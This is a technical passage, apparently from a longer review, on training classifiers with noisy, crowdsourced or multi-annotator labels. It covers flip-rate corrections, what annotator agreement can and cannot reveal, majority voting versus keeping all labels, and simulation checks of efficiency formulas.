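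The result also explains how classifiers can succeed when trained on very bad labels. With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong without moving the ideal boundary, as long as the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes and the correct class remains the most common label.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the learner minimises the number of mistakes. Ordinary logistic regression minimises a different loss, so their result doesn't justify using it on every dataset. In the clinic example, this difference left it with 20.9% error when 17.3% was attainable. The bound also applies only to learners who know nothing about the noise. Someone who knows the two flip rates can get back to 15.9%.

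### Correcting for a known flip rate

The repair keeps the logistic model for the true class but changes the likelihood to compare each noisy label with q instead of τ. The corrected likelihood is no longer concave, so an algorithm could stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. Song, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels*, prove that with a fixed number of features and enough examples, the corrected likelihood has only one stationary point with high probability.

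They compare it with a convex alternative that changes the labels instead of the model. Under uniform noise, it replaces each label z̃ with (z̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 20% a positive label becomes 1.33 and a negative one −0.33. The adjusted labels average τ at every point, and using them in the ordinary logistic loss gives a consistent estimate. The estimate is less precise because the loss weights examples as if they had gold labels, but the noisy labels on easy examples vary far more than gold ones would.

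The corrected likelihood also shows how much information a noisy label retains. A small change in β moves τ by τ(1 − τ)x, and so moves q by (1 − 2ε)τ(1 − τ)x. A yes-or-no label with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so its Fisher information is the square of that movement divided by the variance. Dividing again by the gold label's information, τ(1 − τ)xx′, leaves the share that the noisy label keeps:

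share kept = (1 − 2ε)² τ(1 − τ) / [q(1 − q)].

Song and colleagues' information matrix reduces to this when both flip rates equal ε. Since q(1 − q) equals ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)²τ(1 − τ), the flips add the same variance ε(1 − ε) to every label. This does limited damage on the boundary, where a gold label is already as variable as it can be. Gold labels hardly vary far from the boundary, so most of a noisy label's variance there comes from the flips. With ε = 20%, the share of information kept is 0.36 at τ = 0.5, 0.17 at τ = 0.9, 0.10 at τ = 0.95 and 0.02 at τ = 0.99.

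The value on the boundary is (1 − 2ε)², the inverse of the factor in Cannings and colleagues' result. Nearest-neighbour classifiers depend only on labels close to the boundary, so noise hurts them only as much as it reduces the value of a label there. Logistic regression also learns from examples further out, where noise reduces a label's value more.

One-sided errors follow a different pattern. If a fifth of malignant lesions are labeled benign and no benign lesion is labeled malignant, the share kept is 0.79 at τ = 0.05 but only 0.17 at τ = 0.95. Song and colleagues study protein data with this kind of noise, where a screen confirms that some sequences work and the rest of the sample contains both working and broken ones. By the figures they report, treating the rest as broken mislabels about 17% of the working sequences. The flip rate is known here because a separate experiment had measured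 how many of the unscreened sequences work.

Averaged over the texture example, uniform noise makes a label much less useful for locating the boundary. The table gives the value of one label with 20% noise.

| Method | Gold labels per noisy label | Lesions needed to match 100 biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected likelihood | 0.27 | about 365 |
| No correction | 0.23 | about 430 |
| Convex alternative | 0.20 | about 495 |

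An independent reading in the same example is wrong 22.5% of the time, more often than these labels, yet it is worth a full gold label, so the error rate alone is a very poor guide to how much a classifier can learn from a label.

Correcting for label errors improves precision surprisingly little in this example, and the convex method is less precise than no correction. Symmetry keeps the errors from shifting the boundary, so only the predicted probabilities need correcting. With unequal classes or one-sided errors, an uncorrected fit would converge to the wrong boundary and its efficiency would be zero.

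In Song and colleagues' simulations with 2,000 examples, 20 features and flip rates of 10% and 5%, the 95% confidence intervals averaged 0.362 in length for the corrected likelihood and 0.387 for the convex method. In other simulations, with as many features as examples but only ten features that mattered, the convex method's estimates were closer to the true coefficients than the corrected likelihood's. Song and colleagues conjecture that the penalty needed in such problems reduces the convex method's extra variance.

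Correcting for label errors can do more harm than ignoring them if the correction assumes the wrong kind of error. *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome* (Luan, Pan and colleagues, 2005) simulated a telephone survey of farm injuries. Medical records from another study indicated that such interviews missed 31% of injuries and wrongly recorded 1.7% of uninjured people as injured, and that false reports were more common among people who worked longer hours. With 3,687 people, ignoring the errors gave an estimate of the effect of working hours with a mean squared error of 0.007. Correcting for them as if everyone had the same false-report rate raised this to 0.09.

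With 1,000 people, even the right correction raised the mean squared error of the estimated effect of working hours from 0.026 to 0.043, because it doubled the variance while reducing the bias by about two fifths. Luan and colleagues note that the correction does better in larger samples, because variance shrinks with sample size and bias does not.

### The ceiling of one gold label

Several annotators can make up for the flips, but their labels cannot carry more information about how features relate to class than the true class does. This follows from the data-processing inequality if the labels are corrupted copies of the true class, because they then depend on the features only through that class.

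The argument is easy to follow in terms of the score. For a gold label z the score is (z − τ)x. An analyst with only noisy labels can work out w, the probability that the lesion is malignant given its features and all its labels, and the score of the noisy data is (w − τ)x. Averaged over possible sets of labels,

τ(1 − τ) = variance of w + average of w(1 − w).

The left side is the gold label's contribution, and the variance of w is the noisy labels' contribution. The last term is the doubt about the true class that remains after seeing all the noisy labels. It can't be negative, so the noisy labels never contribute more than the gold label, and they contribute as much only when no doubt remains.

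For a lesion at τ = 0.5, one label with ε = 20% moves w to 0.8 or 0.2. The variance of w is then 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the true class, so the share kept is 0.36, as before. The next table extends this calculation to larger panels with independent flips and known ε.

| Labels per lesion | Uniform noise, τ = 0.5 | Uniform noise, τ = 0.95 | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 1 |
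| 3 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 7 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | no limit |

On the boundary, each further label adds less than the one before. At τ = 0.95, the first few labels reinforce one another, so three are worth more than four times as much as one. Labels are useful there for spotting the rare benign lesion, but a single benign vote isn't enough, because the lesion is still 83% likely to be malignant. Three benign votes out of three lower that probability to 23%.

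The noisy labels for a lesion cannot together teach the classifier more than one gold label would, as long as the features influence the annotators' answers only through the true class. This holds even if annotators differ in skill, favour one class, or make the same mistakes. If ε has to be estimated from the same data, the noisy labels teach even less.

The ceiling does not apply to independent readers, because they see the features directly. Even when they share a mistaken view, five of them are worth 3.67 gold labels under the efficiency formula with α0 = 10. A project that already has biopsies therefore gains nothing from adding corrupted copies of the biopsy results, but it may gain a lot from adding clinicians who look at the lesions for themselves.

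### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Often the only evidence about annotators' errors is how often they agree. If each annotator independently flips the true label with the same probability ε on every example, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². At ε = 20%, they agree 68% of the time.

Annotators who never make a slip can agree just as often as annotators who do. If the bell curves in the texture example were centered at −0.72 and +0.72 instead of −1 and +1, two independent readers would also agree on 68% of lesions, because more lesions would be ambiguous. Their labels would be wrong 32% of the time instead of 20%, yet each would be worth one gold label, more than a label with uniform noise can ever be worth.

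Methods that estimate noise from agreement have to assume one of the two accounts. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotators Disagree*, assume that all annotators share the same symmetric error rates, that their errors are independent given the true class, and that the analyst knows how common each class is. The table of how often two annotators give each pair of answers then determines the error rates through a matrix square root. With two equally common classes and an agreement rate A, the calculation reduces to

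ε = ½[1 − √(2A − 1)],

which returns 20% for an agreement rate of 68%.

The same formula is misleading when applied to independent readers. Such readers agree on 77.5% of lesions in the original texture example, which the formula converts into a flip rate of 13%. But their labels are already fair draws from τ, so they need no correction. Correcting for the 13% would turn a true 80% chance of malignancy into 90%.

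Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, need weaker assumptions. Each annotator can have separate error rates for the two classes, and the analyst need not know how common the classes are. Three informative annotators are enough, or two if a classifier's scores can divide the examples into two groups with different proportions of positives. The analyst can observe three rates in each group: how often the first annotator answers "positive", how often the second does, and how often both do. This gives six equations for six unknowns: the four error rates and the proportion of positives in each group.

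Their approach still assumes that, within each true class, errors don't depend on the score, which excludes noise driven by how hard a case is. The two-annotator version can't be used to test that assumption because it has as many unknowns as equations.

A better test uses the features, by plotting agreement against each lesion's score. Under uniform noise, the plot would be a flat line at 68%. With independent readers, agreement would fall from 96% for lesions with a score of 2 to 50% for lesions at the boundary.

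The conditional correlation ρ measures the same difference. It is zero for independent readers. For uniform noise it equals exactly the share of information that one label keeps, so at ε = 20% it is 0.36 on the boundary and 0.10 at τ = 0.95. Agreement beyond what the features predict does not prove that the annotators' labels are copies of the true class, because a panel with a shared misconception and an α0 of about 1.8 would also have a correlation of 0.36 on the boundary. The test also requires a good model of τ, because a model that misses an important feature makes independent readers look correlated.

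Without outside evidence, it can be impossible to tell from noisy labels how the feature relates to the true class. Song and colleagues construct two populations that produce identical noisy data, even though they differ in this relation and in their feature-dependent flip rates. Even when flip rates depend only on the true class, they can be identified from a single set of labels only if the logistic curve is exactly right, and small departures from it can change the estimates a great deal.

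Gold labels on a small, well-chosen subset can show which of the two accounts is correct. Among 30 lesions near the boundary, an annotator with 20% uniform noise should match the biopsy about 24 times, and an independent reader about 15 times. A random sample would be less efficient because it would include many moderately difficult lesions on which the two accounts predict similar error rates. Some biopsies should also go to lesions that look entirely clear, where uniform noise would still produce frequent errors and independent readings almost none.

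## Theory: keeping every label or taking a majority vote

Projects that collect several labels per example often publish only one. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) mention a set of skin-lesion images in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases and a consensus of physicians determines the benign ones, with no record of who disagreed. Taking a consensus usually makes the labels more accurate. Cheng and colleagues first asked in 2022 whether it also makes the classifier better, and returned to the question in an October 2026 revision.

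### Two classifiers from the same labels

In this model, annotators are independent and share no misconceptions (ρ = 0), and their errors depend on how difficult the example is. There is no separate true class, so the correct answer for an example is the more likely label. The aim is to recover the coefficients β that generate the labels.

Cheng and colleagues compare two logistic regression classifiers built from the same data. One is trained on all n × m labels, and the other on the majority vote for each of the n examples, with ties broken by a coin toss.

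Each classifier is judged on the direction and length of its coefficient vector. The direction determines the boundary, while the length, written t here, affects only how fast the predicted probabilities move from one half towards 0 or 1 as a point moves away from the boundary.

Suppose the features follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. As the number of examples grows, the variance of the estimated direction approaches

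- all labels: 1 / (n · m · t² · average of τ(1 − τ))
- majority votes: b / (n · t · √m), for large m,

where b is a constant. With 25 annotators, keeping every label cuts the variance by a factor of 25, while voting cuts it by a factor of the order of 5.

The constants turn out to matter little in the texture example. It has only one feature, so the position of the boundary takes the place of the direction, and because the example is symmetric the same formulas apply. The table values each panel of independent readers in gold labels per lesion. (As before, the figures for the texture example are calculations from the formulas, not results that the papers report.)

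| Annotators, m | All labels | Logistic regression on votes | Best possible use of votes | Slope fitted to votes (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 18.1 |

Taking a majority vote discards most of the information in a large panel's labels, but the vote of five independent readers still gives a classifier about as much information on where the boundary lies as two biopsies would. The vote behaves much like the opinion of the clinician described earlier, whose log-odds were double the true ones and whose opinion was also worth about 2.1 gold labels.

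The gap between 25 and 4.8 depends on the annotators being independent. If they share mistaken views with α0 = 10, all 25 labels together are worth only 7.9.

### Where the information goes

A label is informative only if both answers were possible. In the texture example, both answers have at least a 5% chance for 67% of the lesions when a single label is collected. When the label is the majority vote of 25 clinicians, both have that chance only for lesions with τ between 0.34 and 0.66, which make up 16% of the total. With 100 clinicians, the share is 8%.

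The share of positive answers among m annotators differs from τ by roughly 1/√m. The majority is uncertain only when τ is within about 1/√m of one half, so only about a fraction 1/√m of the examples still carries information after the vote. Cheng and colleagues use this argument to explain the missing factor of √m.

Voting wastes relatively little on the boundary itself, where the majority vote of 25 clinicians is worth 16 gold labels out of a possible 25. The vote is worth 3 at τ = 0.7 and 0.0002 at τ = 0.9. Twenty-five answers about a lesion with τ = 0.9 typically include two or three dissents, which distinguish it from a lesion with τ = 0.99. The majority vote discards those dissents and comes out malignant for both lesions.

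### Why voting makes a classifier overconfident

A classifier trained on majority votes learns how likely the majority is to say "malignant", which differs from the probability that the lesion is malignant. A majority of 25 independent readers will say "malignant" 85% of the time if τ is 0.6, and 98% of the time if τ is 0.7.

Logistic regression on majority votes fits this steeper pattern by inflating its coefficients, which Cheng and colleagues prove grow in proportion to √m. In the texture example with normally distributed features, they are about 0.91√m times their true values for large panels. With 25 clinicians, the fitted slope is 9.1 instead of 2, and the classifier predicts an 86% chance of malignancy at τ = 0.6 and 98% at τ = 0.7. Adding annotators makes the inflation worse, and training on more lesions does not correct it. Logistic regression on all the labels avoids the problem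 because its coefficients converge to the true ones.

Checking the classifier's calibration against fresh majority votes will not reveal any problem, because its probabilities fit the votes quite well. According to Hanada and Futami, when noise is class-conditional and the panel has a fixed size, noisy labels generally bias an estimate of calibration with respect to the true class, and adding examples or taking a majority vote may not remove the bias.

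### What no method can recover from votes

Cheng and colleagues show that no method can extract much more from majority votes than ordinary logistic regression does, even though logistic regression assumes the wrong curve for them. They calculate the Fisher information in the votes, assuming that every annotator follows the same logistic curve, and use it to show that no estimator that sees only features and votes can improve on the 1/√m rate, which logistic regression already attains. In the texture example with 25 clinicians, logistic regression extracts the equivalent of 4.8 gold labels out of an available 4.9.

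Majority votes are less useful for calibration. An analyst who knows that each vote came from 25 independent logistic readers can fit the correct curve and remove the slope's inflation, but the resulting estimate is imprecise. A larger panel's vote is more accurate but gives less information about probabilities. For estimating the slope, a vote of 25 clinicians is worth 0.39 of a gold label, and a vote of 100 is worth 0.19.

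The analyst can't recover the length of β without knowing the number of annotators and the shape of their curve. Cheng and colleagues show that for any other length and any other panel size, some curve would produce votes with the same distribution. For example, a small panel with a steep curve can produce the same distribution of votes as a large panel with a shallow one.

### Ambiguous and clear-cut problems

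The 1/√m rate depends on how many examples lie near the boundary. Cheng and colleagues describe this with a noise exponent, written γ here. The share of examples whose class probability is within a small distance δ of one half is proportional to δ^γ, so a larger γ means fewer examples near the boundary. γ is 1 in the texture example, as it is with bell-curve features.

The variance falls as 1/m for any γ when every label is kept, and as 1/m^((2 − γ)/2) when the labels are reduced to a majority vote. Ignoring constants, 25 annotators reduce the variance as follows.

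| Noise exponent γ | All labels | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 11 |
| 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.2 |

When nearly every example is about equally likely to get either label, majority voting does little harm, because the majority is still in doubt on most examples. When γ exceeds 2, adding annotators makes the direction estimated from votes less precise, because almost no examples remain in doubt and many different boundaries separate the votes perfectly or nearly so. If a boundary separates them perfectly, logistic regression has no solution, since larger coefficients always fit better.

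The lower rows of the table imply fewer classification mistakes than they seem to, because the figures concern the direction of the boundary. When few examples lie near the boundary, a small error in its direction misclassifies very few.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict this in *To Aggregate or Not?*, where they recommend keeping labels separate when noise is high or annotators are few, and combining them when annotators are many. But they assume that each label is the true class, flipped with a probability that depends on that class. They also compare upper bounds on the error of each approach, not the errors themselves. For ordinary losses, the bounds favour separate labels only if voting lowers the labels' error rate by less than a threshold that shrinks as the number of examples grows. With enough examples, the bounds favour voting whenever it makes the labels more accurate.

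Voting loses much less information when the labels are corrupted copies of the true label than when they come from independent readers, whose labels hold more information to lose. If five annotators each independently flip 20% of true labels, their majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. On the boundary, that majority vote is worth 0.78 of a gold label, compared with 0.81 for the five labels kept separate and used with the correct likelihood. At τ = 0.95 the gap is larger, with the vote worth 0.41 and the separate labels 0.66. With 25 such annotators, the vote is practically a gold label, which is the most that corrupted copies can be worth.

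### When the assumed curve is wrong

The results so far apply when the all-label classifier uses the correct model of the labels. Cheng and colleagues next let each annotator's probability of giving the positive answer follow a different curve, which need not be logistic. They still assume that all annotators are more likely than not to give the positive answer on the same side of the same boundary. They also assume that the features vary along β independently of how they vary in other directions, as in a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

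Under these conditions, both classifiers still converge to the right direction. The variance of the all-label classifier, however, now has the form

(A + B/m) / n,

where B comes from the randomness of individual labels and A from the average squared gap between the fitted curve and the annotators' average curve. Only B shrinks as annotators are added. An unlimited panel would reveal the exact share of positive answers for every example in the training set, but a curve of the wrong shape would still miss those shares, too high in some places and too low in others. The estimate would then depend on which examples happened to be in the sample, and only more examples can cure that.

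The majority-vote classifier keeps its 1/√m rate because the exact shape of the annotators' curves hardly affects it. Outside a narrow band around the boundary, repeated majority votes on the same example would almost always give the same label, and the fitted curve becomes steep enough to match. With enough annotators, the majority-vote classifier therefore outperforms the all-label classifier.

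Suppose the clinicians in the texture example are independent readers who accidentally reverse a fifth of their answers at random, so that ordinary logistic regression can't match their probabilities. With 25 such clinicians, the all-label classifier gets the equivalent of 4.6 gold labels per lesion, and the vote gets just under 3. The all-label classifier can never get more than 21, and voting eventually overtakes it, but only with about 1,200 clinicians per lesion. Voting would overtake it with fewer clinicians if the mismatch were worse, but a visibly wrong curve does not by itself justify voting with a panel of ordinary size.

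### Learning each annotator's curve

Differences in skill among labelers are enough to make the all-label model wrong, because the average of logistic curves with different slopes is not a logistic curve. Cheng and colleagues show that estimating those differences restores the 1/m rate.

The general procedure first makes a rough estimate of the direction, for instance from a small, separate part of the data. It then plots each annotator's answers against the resulting score and fits a curve that never decreases. Finally, it uses these curves to estimate the coefficients again from all the labels. The fitted curves only have to converge to the true ones, however slowly.

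In a simpler version, each annotator j has a single expertise parameter αⱼ and answers "positive" with log-odds αⱼβ′x. An annotator with αⱼ = 0 guesses at random, and one with a very large αⱼ almost always picks the more likely class. Cheng and colleagues assume that some crowdsourcing method supplies good estimates of these parameters. Not every method does. For example, Dawid and Skene's method estimates error rates rather than the slopes this model needs.

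If twelve clinicians on a panel have log-odds half the true ones and the other twelve have log-odds double the true ones, a majority vote is worth about 6 gold labels per lesion. Ordinary logistic regression on all 24 labels is worth about 17, even though it wrongly treats the clinicians as alike. Using the right curve for each clinician, which accounts for who is reliable, nearly doubles that to about 30, so a majority vote discards most of the labels' value.

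### When only voting finds the best classifier

In all these cases, a wrong curve reduces precision, but the classifier still ends up with the right boundary. This result depends on the convenient assumption about the features. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026) drops that assumption and reaches a conclusion far more favourable to voting.

Minimising a classifier's number of mistakes directly is impractical, because small changes in the coefficients usually leave that number unchanged. Training therefore minimises a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. A substitute loss is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data also leads to the lowest possible error rate. For two classes, the logistic loss is consistent as long as the classifier can take any shape. Cheng and Duchi examine linear classifiers in cases where the best possible rule is itself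 linear, so a linear classifier can match it.

The logistic loss can fail even then. Suppose that lesions are split equally among scores of −1, 0 and 1, and that 2.5%, 60% and 78% of these groups are malignant. (These numbers are an illustration, not Cheng and Duchi's.) The best rule classifies the upper two groups as malignant, and a linear boundary anywhere between −1 and 0 does this. Logistic regression with unlimited data predicts malignancy probabilities of 10%, 45% and 86%, so it classifies the middle group as benign. It misclassifies 28.2% of lesions, compared with 21.5% for the best rule.

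Adding more lesions or more labels per lesion doesn't change this result, as long as the analyst enters each label separately. Biopsies don't change it either, however many there are, because a gold label is also a single draw from τ. But if three independent readers vote on each lesion, this classifier's prediction for the middle group rises to 52%, which is on the correct side of one half. With five readers, it rises to 58%.

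Cheng and Duchi prove that, for any convex loss of this kind and any direction, there is a population in which a linear boundary in that direction is the best rule, yet the boundary that minimises the loss is nearly at right angles to it. Majority voting removes this mismatch as the number of annotators grows. The votes approach the best rule's answers, and a linear classifier can then drive the loss towards zero, but only by agreeing with those answers.

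With three or more classes, the failure occurs even with bell-curve features, which would prevent it with two classes. Cheng and Duchi take a population that follows the multiclass logistic model exactly and replace the labels in a very small region with random guesses. This can turn the coefficients in the wrong direction, although the best rule has not changed. Majority voting again recovers the right answer in the limit, provided that the class with the highest score is always the most likely label.

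Most of these guarantees hold only as the number of annotators, m, goes to infinity, and Cheng and Duchi list results for fixed m among the main open problems. They do have one result for finite m, which applies to classifiers of any form. If the most likely answer leads by a fixed margin on every example, the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. With that many votes, almost any loss works, as long as it would identify the right class from clean labels. If the lead can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of annotators is guaranteed to be enough.

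### Ranking from comparisons

The strongest argument for combining labels comes from ranking. People struggle to score a long list of items consistently but can usually say which of two they prefer, so the data are single comparisons. The standard approach gives each item a score and applies a convex penalty that grows as the loser's score rises relative to the winner's.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, found that this often fails. They looked for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons, weighted by importance. This order is so hard to compute that no loss that can be minimised efficiently is consistent unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also found that two common families of convex loss are inconsistent even in populations where the best order is easy to find because preferences reinforce one another. In these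 populations, if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C by at least the sum of the two margins.

Cheng and Duchi prove a broader result for a target ranking that is simple to compute. Items are ranked by score, and item A's score is the sum, over every other item, of the share of that item's defeats that came against A. With three or more items, no convex loss on single comparisons is consistent for this ranking.

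To see why, suppose the comparisons form a cycle, with A beating B in 90% of them, B beating C in 5%, and C beating A in 5%. Each item accounts for all of one other item's defeats, so all three have a score of 1 and the correct result is a tie. Tiny changes in the percentages can break the tie in favour of any of the six possible orders. A consistent loss would have to give the correct order after each of these changes. Because the loss is convex, equal scores for all three items must then be among its minimizers at the tie.

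The same must hold for any other mixture of the three comparisons. As the share in which A beats B approaches 100%, equal scores must minimise the loss for that comparison alone, and likewise for each of the others. But if equal scores minimise the loss when A always beats B, minimising it does not guarantee that A scores higher than B, so the loss is not consistent after all.

Combining comparisons avoids this problem. Cheng and Duchi collect m independent comparisons for the same question and calculate what share of each item's losses were to each other item. An item's score is the sum of its shares of the other items' losses. An ordinary least-squares regression then predicts these scores from the features. The method skips any batch in which some item never lost, because the shares of that item's losses are undefined. It is consistent once m is at least the number of items, provided that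 every item sometimes loses. Three comparisons per batch are therefore enough for three items, and m doesn't need to go to infinity.

This is because the target is a sum of ratios. A single comparison cannot show what share of B's defeats came from A, but a batch of comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of that share. Duchi and colleagues had already proposed combining preferences before training for much the same reason.

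The negative result covers all possible patterns of preference, but some patterns cause no problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their underlying scores. If real preferences follow that model, logistic regression on single comparisons recovers the scores.

### The assumption that decides

The two papers, which share two authors, make opposite recommendations because they differ in whether they assume the model can match the probabilities with which annotators give each answer. If it can, every label is useful, and majority voting reduces precision by a factor of about √m and loses the classifier's calibration. If it can't, but can still represent the best classification rule, training on separate labels may produce the wrong classifier, while training on majority votes produces the right one once enough annotators label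 each example. Cheng and Duchi leave open the case in which the model can't represent the best rule either.

The analyst can also replace a wrong model. In the example with three groups of lesions, a classifier that estimates each group's probability on its own classifies all three correctly when trained on separate labels, and its probabilities are calibrated. Voting is most attractive when the analyst must use a simple model or can't describe how the labels came about.

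Voting in particular requires most annotators to lean towards the right answer, and both papers build this assumption into their models. If the whole panel leans towards calling some type of benign lesion malignant, adding more annotators makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Individual labels let an analyst check the deciding assumption by grouping examples by predicted probability, score or any other feature and comparing the predictions with the share of annotators who answered "positive". In the three-group example, the middle group would stand out because its prediction is 45% but its positive share is 60%. As Cheng and colleagues point out, releasing all the labels also lets others clean them later, an option they lose if a project releases only the votes.

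## Simulations in which the true answer is known

Most of the theory so far describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, but a hospital may have only 76 videos. Simulations can test whether the formulas hold at realistic sample sizes. A researcher chooses the true class probabilities, draws examples and labels from them, and compares the trained classifier with the best possible rule, which nobody knows for real data. Simulations can't show whether people err in the way the theory assumes, because the researcher programs the annotators' errors.

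### Samples from bell curves

Ahfock and McLachlan drew 500 examples with two features from two bell curves. They trained one logistic regression on gold labels and another on the votes of annotators who share a mistaken view, as in their Dirichlet-multinomial model. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of panel size, overdispersion parameter α0 and distance between the classes. The table compares the efficiency they measured at four distances with the value given by their formula, m(1 + α0)/(m + α0).

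| Annotators, m | α0 | Predicted efficiency | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.58 to 1.82 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.67 | 3.33 to 3.78 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.18 | 8.87 to 9.69 |
| 50 | 1000 | 47.67 | 43.28 to 50.85 |

All 48 of their measured values are within 10% of the prediction. Much of the scatter probably comes from the gold-label runs. For example, with α0 = 1000 and the classes closest together, the measured efficiency was 8% below the prediction for five and ten annotators and 9% below it for fifty. The errors would be similar like this if all three comparisons used the same gold-label classifiers.

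Ahfock and McLachlan could make such a precise check only because they knew the bell curves, which let them calculate each classifier's error rate exactly. At the spacing of the texture example, 500 gold labels leave an excess error of about 0.11 percentage points, and five annotators with α0 = 10 reduce it to 0.03. Measuring one classifier's error rate to within 0.01 points would otherwise take about 13 million test cases.

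In *Leveraging Noisy Manual Labels as Useful Information*, Wu and Liang (2025) prove that the same efficiency formula also applies to the nonzero coefficients in a form of penalised logistic regression. This method adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients so that useless features end up with coefficients of exactly zero. Their version penalises a coefficient less if it was large in an initial fit without the penalty.

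In the simulation, only three of nine correlated features mattered. With 50 annotators and α0 = 1000, the predicted efficiency was 47.7, and the measured efficiency was 40.3 with 100 examples and 48.0 with 2,000. Across twelve combinations of m and α0, the measured efficiency was 7% to 15% below the formula's prediction with 100 examples and within 2% of it with 2,000.

### Real features and simulated annotators

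The formula does much worse when the features come from real data. Ahfock and McLachlan used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, with 569 cases and ten features. They fitted logistic regression to all the cases, treated its predictions as the true class probabilities, and simulated annotators' votes using those probabilities. They trained classifiers on 50 cases and tested them on the other 519, averaging over 100 random splits. Classifiers trained with the recorded diagnoses as gold labels had a test error of 13.3%.

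| Annotators, m | α0 | Test error | Measured efficiency | Predicted efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 11.63% | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.78% | 1.75 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 1000 | 10.06% | 1.65 | 4.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.99% | 4.33 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 1000 | 5.54% | 18.65 | 91.00 |

Every simulated panel did better than the gold labels, but the gains were far smaller than predicted. Ahfock and McLachlan suggest that they may have underestimated the error rate of the best possible rule. They had to estimate it from the full fit's errors on its own training data, which tends to give too low a figure. An underestimate would add the same amount to both excess errors, pulling their ratio towards 1. They also mention that a limited test set measures error rates imperfectly.

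The first explanation works for the largest panel but not for the small ones. The published figures imply that Ahfock and McLachlan put the best possible error rate at about 5.1%. If it were 5.45%, the efficiency of 100 annotators with α0 = 1000 would be 91, exactly as predicted. The panels of five, however, would match their predictions only if the best possible error rate were between 8.4% and 9.3%, and it cannot be higher than the 5.54% that the largest panel's classifier achieved. Imprecise testing is not enough to explain the mismatch either, since the standard errors of the average test errors are below 0.4 percentage points.

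Fifty training cases are also far too few for a large-sample formula to be accurate when there are eleven coefficients to estimate. As a rough illustration, if the two classes followed bell curves with a best possible error rate of 5.1%, most cases would be easy to classify, and 50 of them would carry only as much information about the intercept as eight cases on the boundary. The formula would predict an excess error of about 4.2 points for gold labels and 0.85 for five nearly independent annotators (α0 = 1000). The measured figures were 8.2 and 5.0, so both classifiers did worse than predicted, by a larger factor for the one trained on noisy labels.

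One likely reason is that some boundary separates the two classes perfectly in many of these small training sets. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, and Cheng and colleagues point out that the usual large-sample results fail. Adding a few annotators may not help, because five independent annotators agree unanimously on a case with τ = 0.99 about 95% of the time. Ahfock and McLachlan don't report how often their training sets were separable.

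Sample size can't be the whole explanation. Wu and Liang ran a similar test on w8a, a public data set with 300 features and 40,000 training examples. They measured an efficiency of 45.4 for 100 annotators with α0 = 1000, against a predicted 91, and 3.2 for five annotators, against a predicted 5.0. They too blame inaccurate estimates of the error rates. But correcting the estimate of the best possible error rate could raise the five-annotator figure only to about 3.4. Any larger correction would imply that the 100-annotator classifier has a lower error rate than the best possible rule, which is impossible.

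Another possible cause is that the real labels do not follow a logistic curve. The simulated votes follow one by construction, but the efficiency formula assumes that the gold labels do too, and neither test checks this assumption.

Both tests also give the simulated annotators an unfair advantage. Their vote probabilities come from a model fitted to the true labels of every example, including the test examples, so their votes contain information that the gold-label classifier never receives. If anything, this should have made the measured efficiency too high.

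Wu and Liang also suggest using simulated votes in practice. An analyst would fit a model to the available labels, draw artificial votes from its predictions, and train on those votes to try to improve the coefficients. This can't add information about the true coefficients, because the votes depend on the truth only through labels the analyst already has. With enough artificial votes, ordinary logistic regression reproduces the first model, including its errors. Real annotators can add information because they bring knowledge from outside the data set.

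### Estimating annotators' skill from their votes

Projects often combine labels by giving reliable annotators more weight, instead of taking a simple majority. Cheng and colleagues tested two methods that do this, Dawid–Skene and GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). Both use expectation-maximisation, an algorithm for models with a hidden quantity, here the true class.

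Dawid and Skene's alternation between error rates and true classes is an example, here starting from the majority vote. The maximisation step updates the annotators' error rates and the frequency of each class, and the expectation step revises each example's class probabilities by Bayes' theorem:

P(class k given the labels) ∝ P(class k) × product over annotators of P(annotator's label given class k).

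Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the current estimates are that clinician A is right 90% of the time and clinicians B and C are each right 60% of the time. A calls a lesion malignant, and B and C call it benign. The weight for malignant is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for benign is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The lesion therefore has an 80% chance of being malignant, although the majority vote is benign. The next maximisation step counts it as 0.8 of a malignant lesion and 0.2 of a benign one, so A is credited with 0.8 of a correct label, and B and C with 0.2 each.

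Once the estimates converge, the method can produce a hard label, such as "malignant", or a soft label, such as a 0.8 probability of malignancy. It has no outside check on the answer, so if most of the panel shares a bias, it starts from the biased majority and is likely to rate the dissenters as unreliable.

GLAD also allows some examples to be harder than others. In the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, an annotator with ability a labels an example with ease b correctly with probability

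1 / (1 + exp(−ab)).

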